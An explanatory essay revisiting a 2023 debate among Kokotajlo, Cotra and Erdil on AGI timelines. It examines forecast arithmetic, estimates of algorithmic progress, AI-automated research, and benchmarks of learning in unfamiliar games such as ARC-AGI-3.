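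Erdil's method has its own problem, which is how to choose the multiplier. Hofstadter's law doesn't settle this, because it implies that a forecaster who has already doubled an estimate should expect further delay. A record of how long comparable technologies took compared with predictions would help. The closest thing in the conversation was Moravec's factor of about two, but that assumed AI would match the brain in 2037.

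### Does humility make a forecast later?

One reader found Erdil the most persuasive of the three because he had made humbler, more cautious estimates. Someone replied that humility should widen both tails of a forecast. If the best guess is that AGI is X years away, extra uncertainty should make both 2X and X/2 more likely. They made an exception for the planning fallacy, where there is good reason to think the errors mostly go one way. They also warned that the person in the middle of a three-way debate can look humble just for being there, and that people may unfairly call an unusual view arrogant even when the common view is wrong.

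The argument about the tails is correct for the median, which stays the same if a forecaster widens a distribution by equal factors in both directions. The average wait does rise, because a wait can be lengthened without limit but can't be shorter than zero. Cotra made a similar point about Kokotajlo's forecast. When the question is whether something will take four years or more than four, she said, doubt about almost any detail favours "more than four", because there is so little room for it to shorten the forecast. Erdil asked why the same wasn't true of 20 years. She replied that it wasn't an insane thing to believe, but that she knew of many more big, difficult changes across society that had happened over 20 years than over 4.

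A wider distribution alone therefore cannot explain a median of 40 years. Erdil reached it by putting half his probability on a forecast with a much later centre. His reason was that nobody had a concrete plan for reaching AGI by another route. But a model can also be too pessimistic. Cotra's 2020 assumptions about the growth of effective compute, for example, turned out to be too low. Suppose Erdil had moved a fifth of the probability in his later forecast to worlds where AI arrives within ten years because the task is easier than the model implies. With the curves in the table above, his combined median would fall from 40 years to about 26.

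More recent writers have also disagreed about what follows from uncertainty. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to predict precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer gave perhaps a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated in less than two and a half years, and 50% in less than five, and did not think that deferring to other experts made these timelines much longer.

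### How much evidence separates 25% from 50%?

Cotra remarked that her 25% for Kokotajlo's scenario and his 50% differed by "literally one bit of evidence", though the usual calculation gives slightly more. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a number called the Bayes factor, and one bit is a factor of 2. Going from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 50% (odds of 1 to 1) takes a factor of 3, or about 1.6 bits. One bit would move Cotra from 25% to only 40%.

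Her figure is correct for a different quantity, which is how surprised each forecaster would be if the scenario came true. An event with a 50% probability carries one bit of surprise, and one with a 25% probability carries two.

The correction hardly affects her practical point that people will struggle to settle such a small difference by argument. Two observations that each multiplied the odds by 1.7 would almost close the gap. Kokotajlo and Cotra could examine the same demonstration of a new AI system, agree that it favoured his scenario, and still disagree about whether it should multiply the odds by 1.7 or 1.2.

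The same calculation works for the probabilities all three gave for AGI by 2027. In odds, Kokotajlo's 50% is 4 times Cotra's 20%, a difference of two bits, and Cotra's 20% is 3.9 times Erdil's 6%. Bringing Erdil to Kokotajlo's probability would take about four bits of evidence, enough to multiply his odds by nearly 16.

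## Would better algorithms and automated engineers bring the date forward?

Kokotajlo's median of four years depended on AI helping to build its successors. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the dialogue took place, was already good at coding, which is a large part of AI research. He did not think it would take ten years, or 10,000 times as much training computation, to get from GPT-4 to a system that could do a remote OpenAI engineer's work while thinking ten times as fast. He expected such systems to make algorithms improve about ten times faster, even if people still chose what to research.

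### The argument over automated engineers

In the text by Habryka and colleagues, Kokotajlo described the speed-up as a curve that had already begun. At the start, coding assistants helped engineers work slightly faster. Later, every researcher at a leading company would direct a team of virtual engineers that worked at ten times human speed but sometimes made dumb mistakes. At the steepest part, perhaps a million AI agents would do research 10 to 100 times faster than people, who would mostly watch the results come in.

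Habryka objected that extra engineers would not produce more chips. Kokotajlo replied that about half of past progress had come from better algorithms. He said that after the easier algorithmic improvements were made, harder ones would remain, which might take human scientists decades but AI much less time. He guessed that if hardware and compute kept growing at their usual pace, Davidson's takeoff model would still show a rapid acceleration, though a somewhat slower one.

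Kokotajlo's answer assumed that AGI would not need an enormous network. He had once thought that existing models had far too few parameters, but by 2023 he no longer believed this because he had lost confidence in comparisons with the size of the human brain. If AGI did need 100 trillion parameters, he said, automated engineers would use up the easy improvements and then stall until bigger computers arrived.

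Cotra agreed that AI would eventually make research ten times faster, and later a hundred times. She doubted that the first system to look like a machine-learning engineer would speed it up that much. She expected that companies would first have to fit these systems into their work and then reorganize around them, while the systems helped to improve themselves. She thought each half-step between GPT models had taken hard work on many fronts, such as handling long texts efficiently and splitting a model across many chips without leaving any chips idle. She thought a gap of four orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and an automated engineer was roughly right, because it was less than two full GPT generations.

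Another participant compared doubling the pace of AI research to raising AI's yearly economic value from $100 billion to $10 trillion, which is harder than raising it from $1 billion to $100 billion. Kokotajlo replied that the difficulty depended on the date. He thought doubling the pace would be easy in 2023, when there were easy improvements everywhere and plenty of room to spend more.

Erdil expected AI to help researchers without replacing them. He thought the systems of around 2030 might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. In his median world, training runs reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years and then hit supply limits, and software progress slows at the same time. Kokotajlo thought these deficiencies would shrink quickly, and that AI without good research judgement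 could still save a lot of time by doing the engineering.

### Closing a gap of four orders of magnitude

The table shows how much these claims matter by dividing a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute by the total growth per year. Effective compute is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their contributions add when counted in orders of magnitude. Algorithms that double effective compute every year add about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, and computation that grows fivefold a year adds about 0.7. These growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

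| Assumed pace | Algorithms, per year | Computation, per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms double yearly, computation grows fivefold | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4 years |
| Algorithmic progress twice as fast | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 years |
| Algorithmic progress ten times as fast | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 years |
| No speed-up, computation grows twofold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as fast, computation grows twofold | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 years |

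If algorithmic progress became ten times faster, slower growth in computation would delay the date by only about a month. Kokotajlo could therefore accept Habryka's point about chips without changing his own forecast. If algorithmic progress merely doubled in speed, the date would move forward by less than a year, and the supply of chips would still matter a great deal.

The tenfold rows apply only once automated engineers exist, so a forecaster has to estimate two gaps, one up to the engineers and one beyond them. Suppose each gap is two orders of magnitude and the engineers make algorithmic progress ten times faster. The first gap then takes two years and the second about six months. If each gap is instead four orders of magnitude, the engineers only double the pace of algorithmic progress, and growth in computation has slowed to twofold a year by the time they arrive, the two gaps take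 8.4 years in total. The first set of assumptions is closer to Kokotajlo's view and the second to Cotra's, although both forecasters put their medians later than these totals to allow for delays.

### The compute overhang

Cotra expected companies to keep raising their spending on chips until, within three or four years, a single training run cost tens of billions of dollars. She gave a 25% chance that by then AI would be able to replace people in 99% of remote jobs, whether or not employers had adopted it. She expected progress to slow after that, because bigger runs would need more data centres, more chip factories and more of the machines those factories use.

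This expected slowdown makes forecasts cluster. Suppose a forecaster thinks up to ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute could be needed, and gives each one a 10% chance. While effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, each year gets 10% of the probability. If growth falls to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, each year gets only 4%, and the remaining probability is spread far into the future.

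The same slowdown widens the gap between the dates of forecasters who disagree about how much growth AGI requires. If growth runs at one order of magnitude a year for four years and then slows to 0.4, a forecaster who thinks AGI needs four more orders of magnitude expects it in four years, and one who thinks it needs six expects it in nine. If growth stayed at one order of magnitude a year, their dates would be two years apart.

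Growth in training computation has been close to the fivefold rate in the table. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. However, companies stopped scaling up pretraining for a while. This is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies no longer saw enough benefit from larger pretraining runs, and the disappointment that followed GPT-4.5's release in February 2025.

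SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from later training alone. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If this is right, it supports Kokotajlo's belief that researchers could still find large improvements without bigger base models. The support is limited, because OpenAI was also increasing the computation it used for reinforcement learning.

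This pause also differed from the end of the overhang that Cotra had in mind, because companies had found a better use for their chips rather than running out of chips to buy. Her window of three to four years closes between November 2026 and November 2027, so it is too early to judge her 25%.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Erdil's estimate of one doubling a year now looks low beside most published figures. A 2024 study he co-wrote put the gain at about threefold a year, and several later estimates are higher. The published estimates are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for pretraining whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

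The width comes largely from the method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

where k measures how much capability rises with computation and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a gain of about sixfold a year.

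Small changes in k change the estimate a lot because k is in an exponent. One Meta model family gives a gain of fourfold a year and another gives twentyfold, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a similar weakness. It starts from the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, calculates how much growth in effective compute would explain it, and subtracts the growth in actual compute. The result depends on how strongly task length responds to compute, which the paper could estimate from only two model families.

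The table below compares some of the figures, including Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate and the author's personal best guess from Epoch AI's article. The last column shows what share of the growth in effective compute would come from algorithms if training computation grew 4.1-fold a year.

| Source | Yearly gain | Range | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil in the dialogue | 2-fold | – | 33% |
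| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | – | 34% |
| The 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 56% |
| Epoch AI's author | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 62% |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 68% |

Kokotajlo's "half" is in the middle of the table's estimates. Ho and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. On their scale, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 of those units, or 54%, with no growth in computation. Their uncertainty about the 0.3 allows a share anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths. Erdil's claim that algorithms were improving much more slowly than computation was growing fits only the lowest estimates.

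Those averages may still be misleading, because the studies don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three figures of around three- or fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agree only by coincidence. Two of them concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one.

Its author attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Distillation lets a company catch up cheaply, but someone must build the larger model first, so gains of this kind would bring the first AGI closer by little, if at all.

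GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies a millionfold improvement between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge credits most of the improvement to better training data, though he thinks real changes in algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

Patel and Han tested the idea on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They compared changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with changes in public training data over the same period. Data seemed to matter more, but they warned against concluding that the work on models had been unimportant.

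How much automated engineers would speed up AI progress depends partly on what kind of data that progress requires. An AI engineer could write filters for web text or build practice environments for reinforcement learning, but it could less easily produce records of how people do thousands of different jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that collecting millions of examples for every job would take years or decades. It concludes that the need for data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but probably not stop it.

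There is some evidence that overall progress sped up after the dialogue. Ho and colleagues found that leading models began improving almost twice as fast in about April 2024, several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Companies did not yet have useful coding agents either, so the speedup is not evidence that AI was accelerating its own development. The method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

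### Do better algorithms need more computation?

Experiments on the sources of past gains have provided the best support for Habryka's objection. The 2024 study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same result. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformers used in current language models, produced a gain of less than tenfold at that scale.

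The missing gains appeared in comparisons of models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

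On this account, much of what looks like steady discovery comes from a few old discoveries that help more as companies buy more computation. They would help less if computation grew more slowly, as Erdil assumed in his median world. In the earlier illustration, slowing the growth of computation from fivefold to twofold lengthened the wait from 4 to 6.7 years. If algorithmic gains slowed in proportion, the wait would be about 9.3 years.

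Automated engineers would also have a harder job. An idea that helps only modestly in a small experiment may matter most at full scale, and some ideas that help large models could even make small ones worse. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to decide which ideas to test at full scale.

These results are far from conclusive. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying them to 2023 budgets means extending the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that companies developed after 2023. Epoch AI points out that capabilities rose in the year before its article appeared, even though training computation didn't grow much. Better data explains this rise more easily than scale does.

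### Figures from inside one laboratory

By 2026, companies had AI systems that did a large part of their engineering. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company's staff use its Claude models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

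Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Even a real eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by less than eightfold. If coding took 60% of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the researcher's work as a whole would be only about 2.1 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

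The company also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The answers are impressions, because nobody in the poll did the same work with and without AI. Taken at face value, they fit Cotra's expectation of a gradual acceleration better than Kokotajlo's tenfold speed-up. But they estimate output per person, and a team that produces four times as much doesn't necessarily discover better algorithms four times as fast.

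The strongest results concern tasks with a clear goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up some training code without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the experiment measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computation. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The need to work at full scale was also an obstacle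 in the experiments on algorithms.

Choosing research directions remains AI's weak point, though the gap with human researchers may be closing. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, so these results don't mean that the AI has better judgement than the company's researchers.

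Erdil had worried that the systems of around 2030 might be unable to debug complicated code. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude found the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, doing two or three days' work in about two hours. Erdil also worried that these systems might have poor intuition about research directions, and Anthropic still reports a similar weakness.

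### What outside researchers have found

Outside measurements are fewer and less dramatic. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, or about 4% each on average. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain cost about $2,500 and took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

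METR then had six AI models start from an advanced record, set in March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. At the human rate, however, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of only about 4%, so a small gain does not show that the models were much worse value than people. Different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with Anthropic's 52-fold result. A skilled person can make Anthropic's test code four times faster within a day, whereas contestants had already found most of the easy improvements in the public code. Progress at the frontier of AI research is more like improving the public code.

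The economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's help with research could keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or training computation. This is close to what Kokotajlo expected when he said that a shortage of chips would not prevent a rapid acceleration. They express each influence as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

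(effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of capability on new discoveries) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The first term allows for discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose it is 0.5, and that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% rise in capability increases the rate of discovery by 0.6%, the total is 0.8 and the acceleration fades. If it increases the rate by 1.2%, the total is 1.1 and progress keeps speeding up. These numbers are only illustrative, but a moderate change in one link can determine whether progress keeps speeding up.

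To apply the condition to real data, they measured capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it is not fully independent of the companies' own accounts.

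An effect below the threshold can still bring AGI forward. If each one-point rise in the index made research 9% more productive, a ten-point rise would make it about 2.4 times as productive. Progress would be faster than without AI's help, but would keep accelerating only with more people and computation. This path is closer to Cotra's ramp than to the steep final part of Kokotajlo's curve.

The feedback could also weaken if data, human judgement or computation for experiments runs short. Epoch AI's article predicts that computation will be a strong bottleneck, but still gives perhaps a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the people who built the economic model call its calibration a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

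Cunningham and colleagues consider the most uncertain part of the model to be how much an increase in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Cotra also differed on this, with Kokotajlo predicting a tenfold speed-up and Cotra a slower ramp. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish to reduce the uncertainty, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computation, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

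## Must AI learn unfamiliar tasks as readily as people do?

Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet people with much the same genes now build rockets and run companies. Cotra took this example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and pointed out that the language models of 2023 could not extend their abilities nearly as far. Erdil saw this weakness as an important reason AI would not transform the economy soon. Kokotajlo and Cotra expected automated engineers, but if Erdil was right, these would keep failing at unfamiliar tasks.

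### Transfer and in-context learning

The participants discussed both transfer to unfamiliar tasks and in-context learning. In-context learning means that a model learns from the material it is given during use, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A worker in a new job needs both abilities, because old skills cover part of the job and the worker has to pick up the rest from a few examples.

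People had praised GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for its in-context learning. In the dialogue that Habryka and colleagues published, Cotra called this one of the weakest claims for the model. In a typical demonstration, a user typed a couple of English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, and GPT-3 translated it. But GPT-3 had already learned English and French in training, so it learned from the examples only that the task was to translate one into the other.

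Cotra agreed that GPT-4 was much better. A user could explain the rules of a party game such as French Toast and GPT-4 would play it, though she thought it plausible that GPT-4 already knew the game. She still considered its in-context learning well below human level, whereas many of its specific skills, such as coding, were very strong. She suspected this was why experimental agents built on language models had "fallen over" at tasks like setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

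Kokotajlo asked why in-context learning had to get much better before AGI. Cotra answered that AI could transform the world without that improvement, because developers had two substitutes. Models already learn a great deal about human professions in training, so they have less to learn on the job. Developers can also have a model reason aloud about the lessons of each experience and store them in an external memory that it consults later. She expected both substitutes to work, though they would require larger models or more engineering.

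Requiring AI to learn as readily as people do can push a forecast back by years. Human-like learning was Cotra's main reason for including longer training horizons in her 2020 report, where the medium-horizon estimate is about 3.5 orders of magnitude above the short-horizon one. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, dropping this requirement can bring the forecast date forward by about three and a half years. If growth has slowed to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the same change can bring it forward by almost nine years.

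### Robustness and the tic-tac-toe example

Cotra put adversarial robustness in the same category. It is the ability to behave sensibly when an input is very strange or designed to cause a mistake. People are far better at this than language models were in 2023. She compared the problem to that of self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough five to ten years earlier except in rare or adversarial situations. Handling those exceptions took considerably bigger vision systems and a lot of tinkering with the cars.

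Kokotajlo thought robustness was improving and did not matter very much. He expected agents to notice their errors and recover, so that many agents working in parallel would still make progress. Cotra agreed that recovery mattered most but doubted models would be good enough at it within four years.

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, and any error it doesn't catch is fatal, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time when it catches none. If it catches nine out of ten errors, it finishes 90% of the time, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. But if it makes errors on 5% of steps in unfamiliar work and catches only half of them, it finishes 8% of the time. Weak transfer makes mistakes harder for the agent to recognise, so recovery helps less.

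Erdil said he had been surprised by several reports that GPT-4 was essentially unable to play tic-tac-toe, a game so simple that its full solution could well have been in the training data. Another participant suggested that the problem was the format, since a grid is awkward to represent in a line of text, and that the version of GPT-4 that could read images would presumably play easily. The reply was that a Twitter user had found it couldn't, though nobody in the dialogue had checked.

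Two readers checked Erdil's claim. One posted a conversation in which GPT-4 played normal tic-tac-toe without trouble and, after some extra prompting, worked out a reversed version of the game. The other spent about an hour trying to get GPT-4 to play perfectly and failed, because it followed the rules but often missed chances to win. Erdil's claim was therefore too strong, although GPT-4 clearly had a weakness.

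The example also illustrates unreliability better than it illustrates poor transfer, because if the solution really was in the training data, GPT-4 was failing at something familiar. Erdil called the example anecdotal, but he worried that similar weaknesses would appear throughout the economy once employers tried to replace people with AI.

### The three positions

Erdil did not expect a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, the top of the range in his median world, to produce a system that could take over most human tasks. When Cotra asked whether poor generalisation was the reason, he said it was an important part. He expected the AI of the early 2030s to be very good at some things and incompetent at others, with bizarre failures in between. Such systems would be valuable, but people would have to stay in most jobs to handle what the AI could not.

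Cotra also leaned slightly against human-like transfer arriving within the next decade, but she drew a different conclusion. She compared the AI engineer she had in mind to a grizzly bear. Bears have salmon-catching instincts because their ancestors caught salmon, and the AI engineer would have coding instincts because its developers had trained it specifically to code. She didn't think the AI, given a body, would quickly learn to catch antelope, whereas a Stone Age baby raised today could learn to code. She thought the AI could still speed up AI research enormously, but she expected its specialisation to leave "a bunch of awkward gaps", which is why she found Erdil's slow world plausible.

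Kokotajlo expected the same kind of specialised system and did not think strong transfer was necessary. He found the abstract argument about in-context learning plausible, but weighed it against GPT-4's skill at coding, which made a large speed-up of AI research seem close to him. He even thought the roughness of the first systems supported his view, because it left plenty of room for quick improvement.

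Evidence from AI research has since favoured Cotra and Kokotajlo on this point. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a roughly fourfold gain in output, while leading models scored below 1% on a new test of learning unfamiliar games. Even if the researchers overestimated their gain, large increases in research output evidently don't require strong transfer.

The game researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues make a comparison about coding that is close to Cotra's. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they see programming as a kind of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests. AI has mastered this game because developers have trained it extensively on code. On other tasks, they are closer to Erdil, arguing that an AI that can't handle an unfamiliar video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the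 real world.

### The video-game test

Cotra proposed to Erdil a test of whether an AI system could transfer what it had learned to an unfamiliar task. Developers would train a system to learn new video games, rewarding it according to its score in each. They might use platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels (which are mostly text and pictures). Then they would give it a type of game it had never played, such as a first-person shooter. She asked how Erdil would react if, in 2025, such a system became decent at the shooter after experiencing about an hour of play.

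Erdil said he would probably update "substantially towards agreeing with" Cotra. Extreme transfer would have moved Cotra towards timelines like Kokotajlo's, so a single result could have shortened both Erdil's and Cotra's timelines.

Testing a system on unfamiliar tasks has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, because a high score in a game shows little if the developers trained the system on that game. One participant raised this issue about Kokotajlo's scenario, in which an early 2025 model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try. The participant said that someone with Erdil's views should care a lot about whether the training had included very similar games. Erdil raised his probability of AGI by 2027 only from 12% to 15% at that stage.

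A reader turned Cotra's question into a prediction market on Manifold, *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*, where people bet on whether an AI would pass before 2026 and the price served as a probability. The market's creator promised to judge by the spirit of the original question but changed several of its terms. The AI had to reach "human level" after an hour, while Cotra had asked only for "decent" play. It did not need training on other games, and success in one new type of game was enough. If it was unclear whether the AI had reached human level, three people familiar with the game would vote.

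These terms left some questions open. One trader asked about an AI that could play the strategy game Civilization but got stuck in StarCraft, and the creator confirmed that it would pass. The same trader asked what would happen if the AI had never trained on any video game. The creator replied that any game would then count if it was sufficiently different from what the AI had trained on, but did not specify how different. Someone else warned against reading too much into attempts by Anthropic's Claude to play Pokémon, since Claude apparently had no video-game training and Pokémon is not the easiest kind of game. An earlier commenter had called the task "AGI-hard".

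Traders put the chance at 39% in April 2025, and Manifold showed 26% in July. The fall could reflect the shorter time left rather than greater pessimism about AI. If the monthly chance stayed constant, a 39% chance over the eight and a half months left in mid-April would become about 27% over the five and a half left in mid-July.

### SIMA and the Pokémon runs

SIMA, a family of game-playing agents from Google DeepMind, is the closest match to the test in form. The first version appeared in 2024, and a reader soon cited it in a comment on the dialogue as a sign that Cotra's test might succeed by 2025. DeepMind tested it on about 600 basic skills, each taking at most ten seconds. In a game it had not seen, an agent trained on many other games did almost as well as one trained specifically on that game.

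Its successor, SIMA 2, adds the reasoning of DeepMind's Gemini language models. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the agent sees what a player would see on the screen, follows instructions in ordinary language, and acts through a keyboard and mouse in real time. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that SIMA 2 could act in games it had not been trained on, including ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. The company also reported that SIMA 2 came much closer than the first version to human players' success rate across a wide range of tasks.

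SIMA 2 still falls short of Cotra's test. ASKA and MineDojo were new to the agent, but both are 3D worlds in which players gather materials and build things, and DeepMind's own example of transfer is applying what the agent knows about mining in one game to harvesting in another. That is a much smaller step than going from visual novels to a shooter. SIMA 2 also carries out tasks that someone gives it, whereas Cotra's system would have to find out how to score well and improve over an hour. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the ability extends because, according to The Decoder, only a small group of academic and games-industry partners has access.

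In Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Togelius and his colleagues propose a harder version of the test, in which a single model would have to play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no training on any of them, in roughly the time a person would need. They consider systems like SIMA 2 well short of that.

General language models have made progress by a different route. According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and the newer Claude model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. The blog considers the standard it set in January to have been met, which was to play at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training and with only generic supporting software.

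It also argues that the fairest comparison is how much computation the child and the AI each use to reach the same level. It estimates that a child's brain uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a leading model about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token (a word or part of one). At those rates, a model would have to process 2,500 tokens per second to use as much computation as the child. On this measure, Fable learned the game more efficiently.

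The comparison leaves out training, when a model may have read a great deal about a game as famous as Pokémon. Planned Obsolescence allowed for this in a harder forecast about the card game Slay the Spire 2, which it chose because less had been written about it for a model to memorise than about the first Slay the Spire. The target was to win as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. By August 2026, AI agents with software built for the game had won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

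Epoch AI measured learning more directly with Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. AI systems received the rulebook, a card database and the map, and played the whole game 10 or 30 times. Epoch told them to maximise their score in the last fifth of the playthroughs, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 barely improved, and scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21. Epoch expects that their first attempts were still better than those of many inexperienced people. In 2023, Cotra had described this combination of a lot of knowledge from training and little learning from experience.

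### ARC-AGI-3

The most relevant benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, which Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* to test whether AI agents can explore new situations and infer their goals. It consists of abstract, turn-based games with no time pressure. According to ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the test, the games have no rules or stated goals, so a player has to discover what counts as winning and carry that knowledge into harder levels.

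People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ten newcomers tried each one, and the second-best performance became the human baseline. An AI's score on a level it completes is

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Time spent thinking between moves does not affect the score. The baseline is demanding, since most of the ten newcomers would have scored less than 100%. In the first results, every leading model scored below 1%. Penalties for extra actions do not fully explain these scores, because ARC Prize planned to stop an AI after five times the human count, and a level completed at that limit still scores 4%. Because later levels carry more weight, averages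 this low mean that the models rarely got beyond the opening levels.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a typical failure in which a model solves a level without learning the game. After getting through the level, the model could not use that success to work out which of its actions had been right.

Scores then rose very quickly. The table lists figures from ARC Prize, The Decoder and Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in order of release. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes the model's moves back to the game.

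| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns differ mainly in what information the model retains. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

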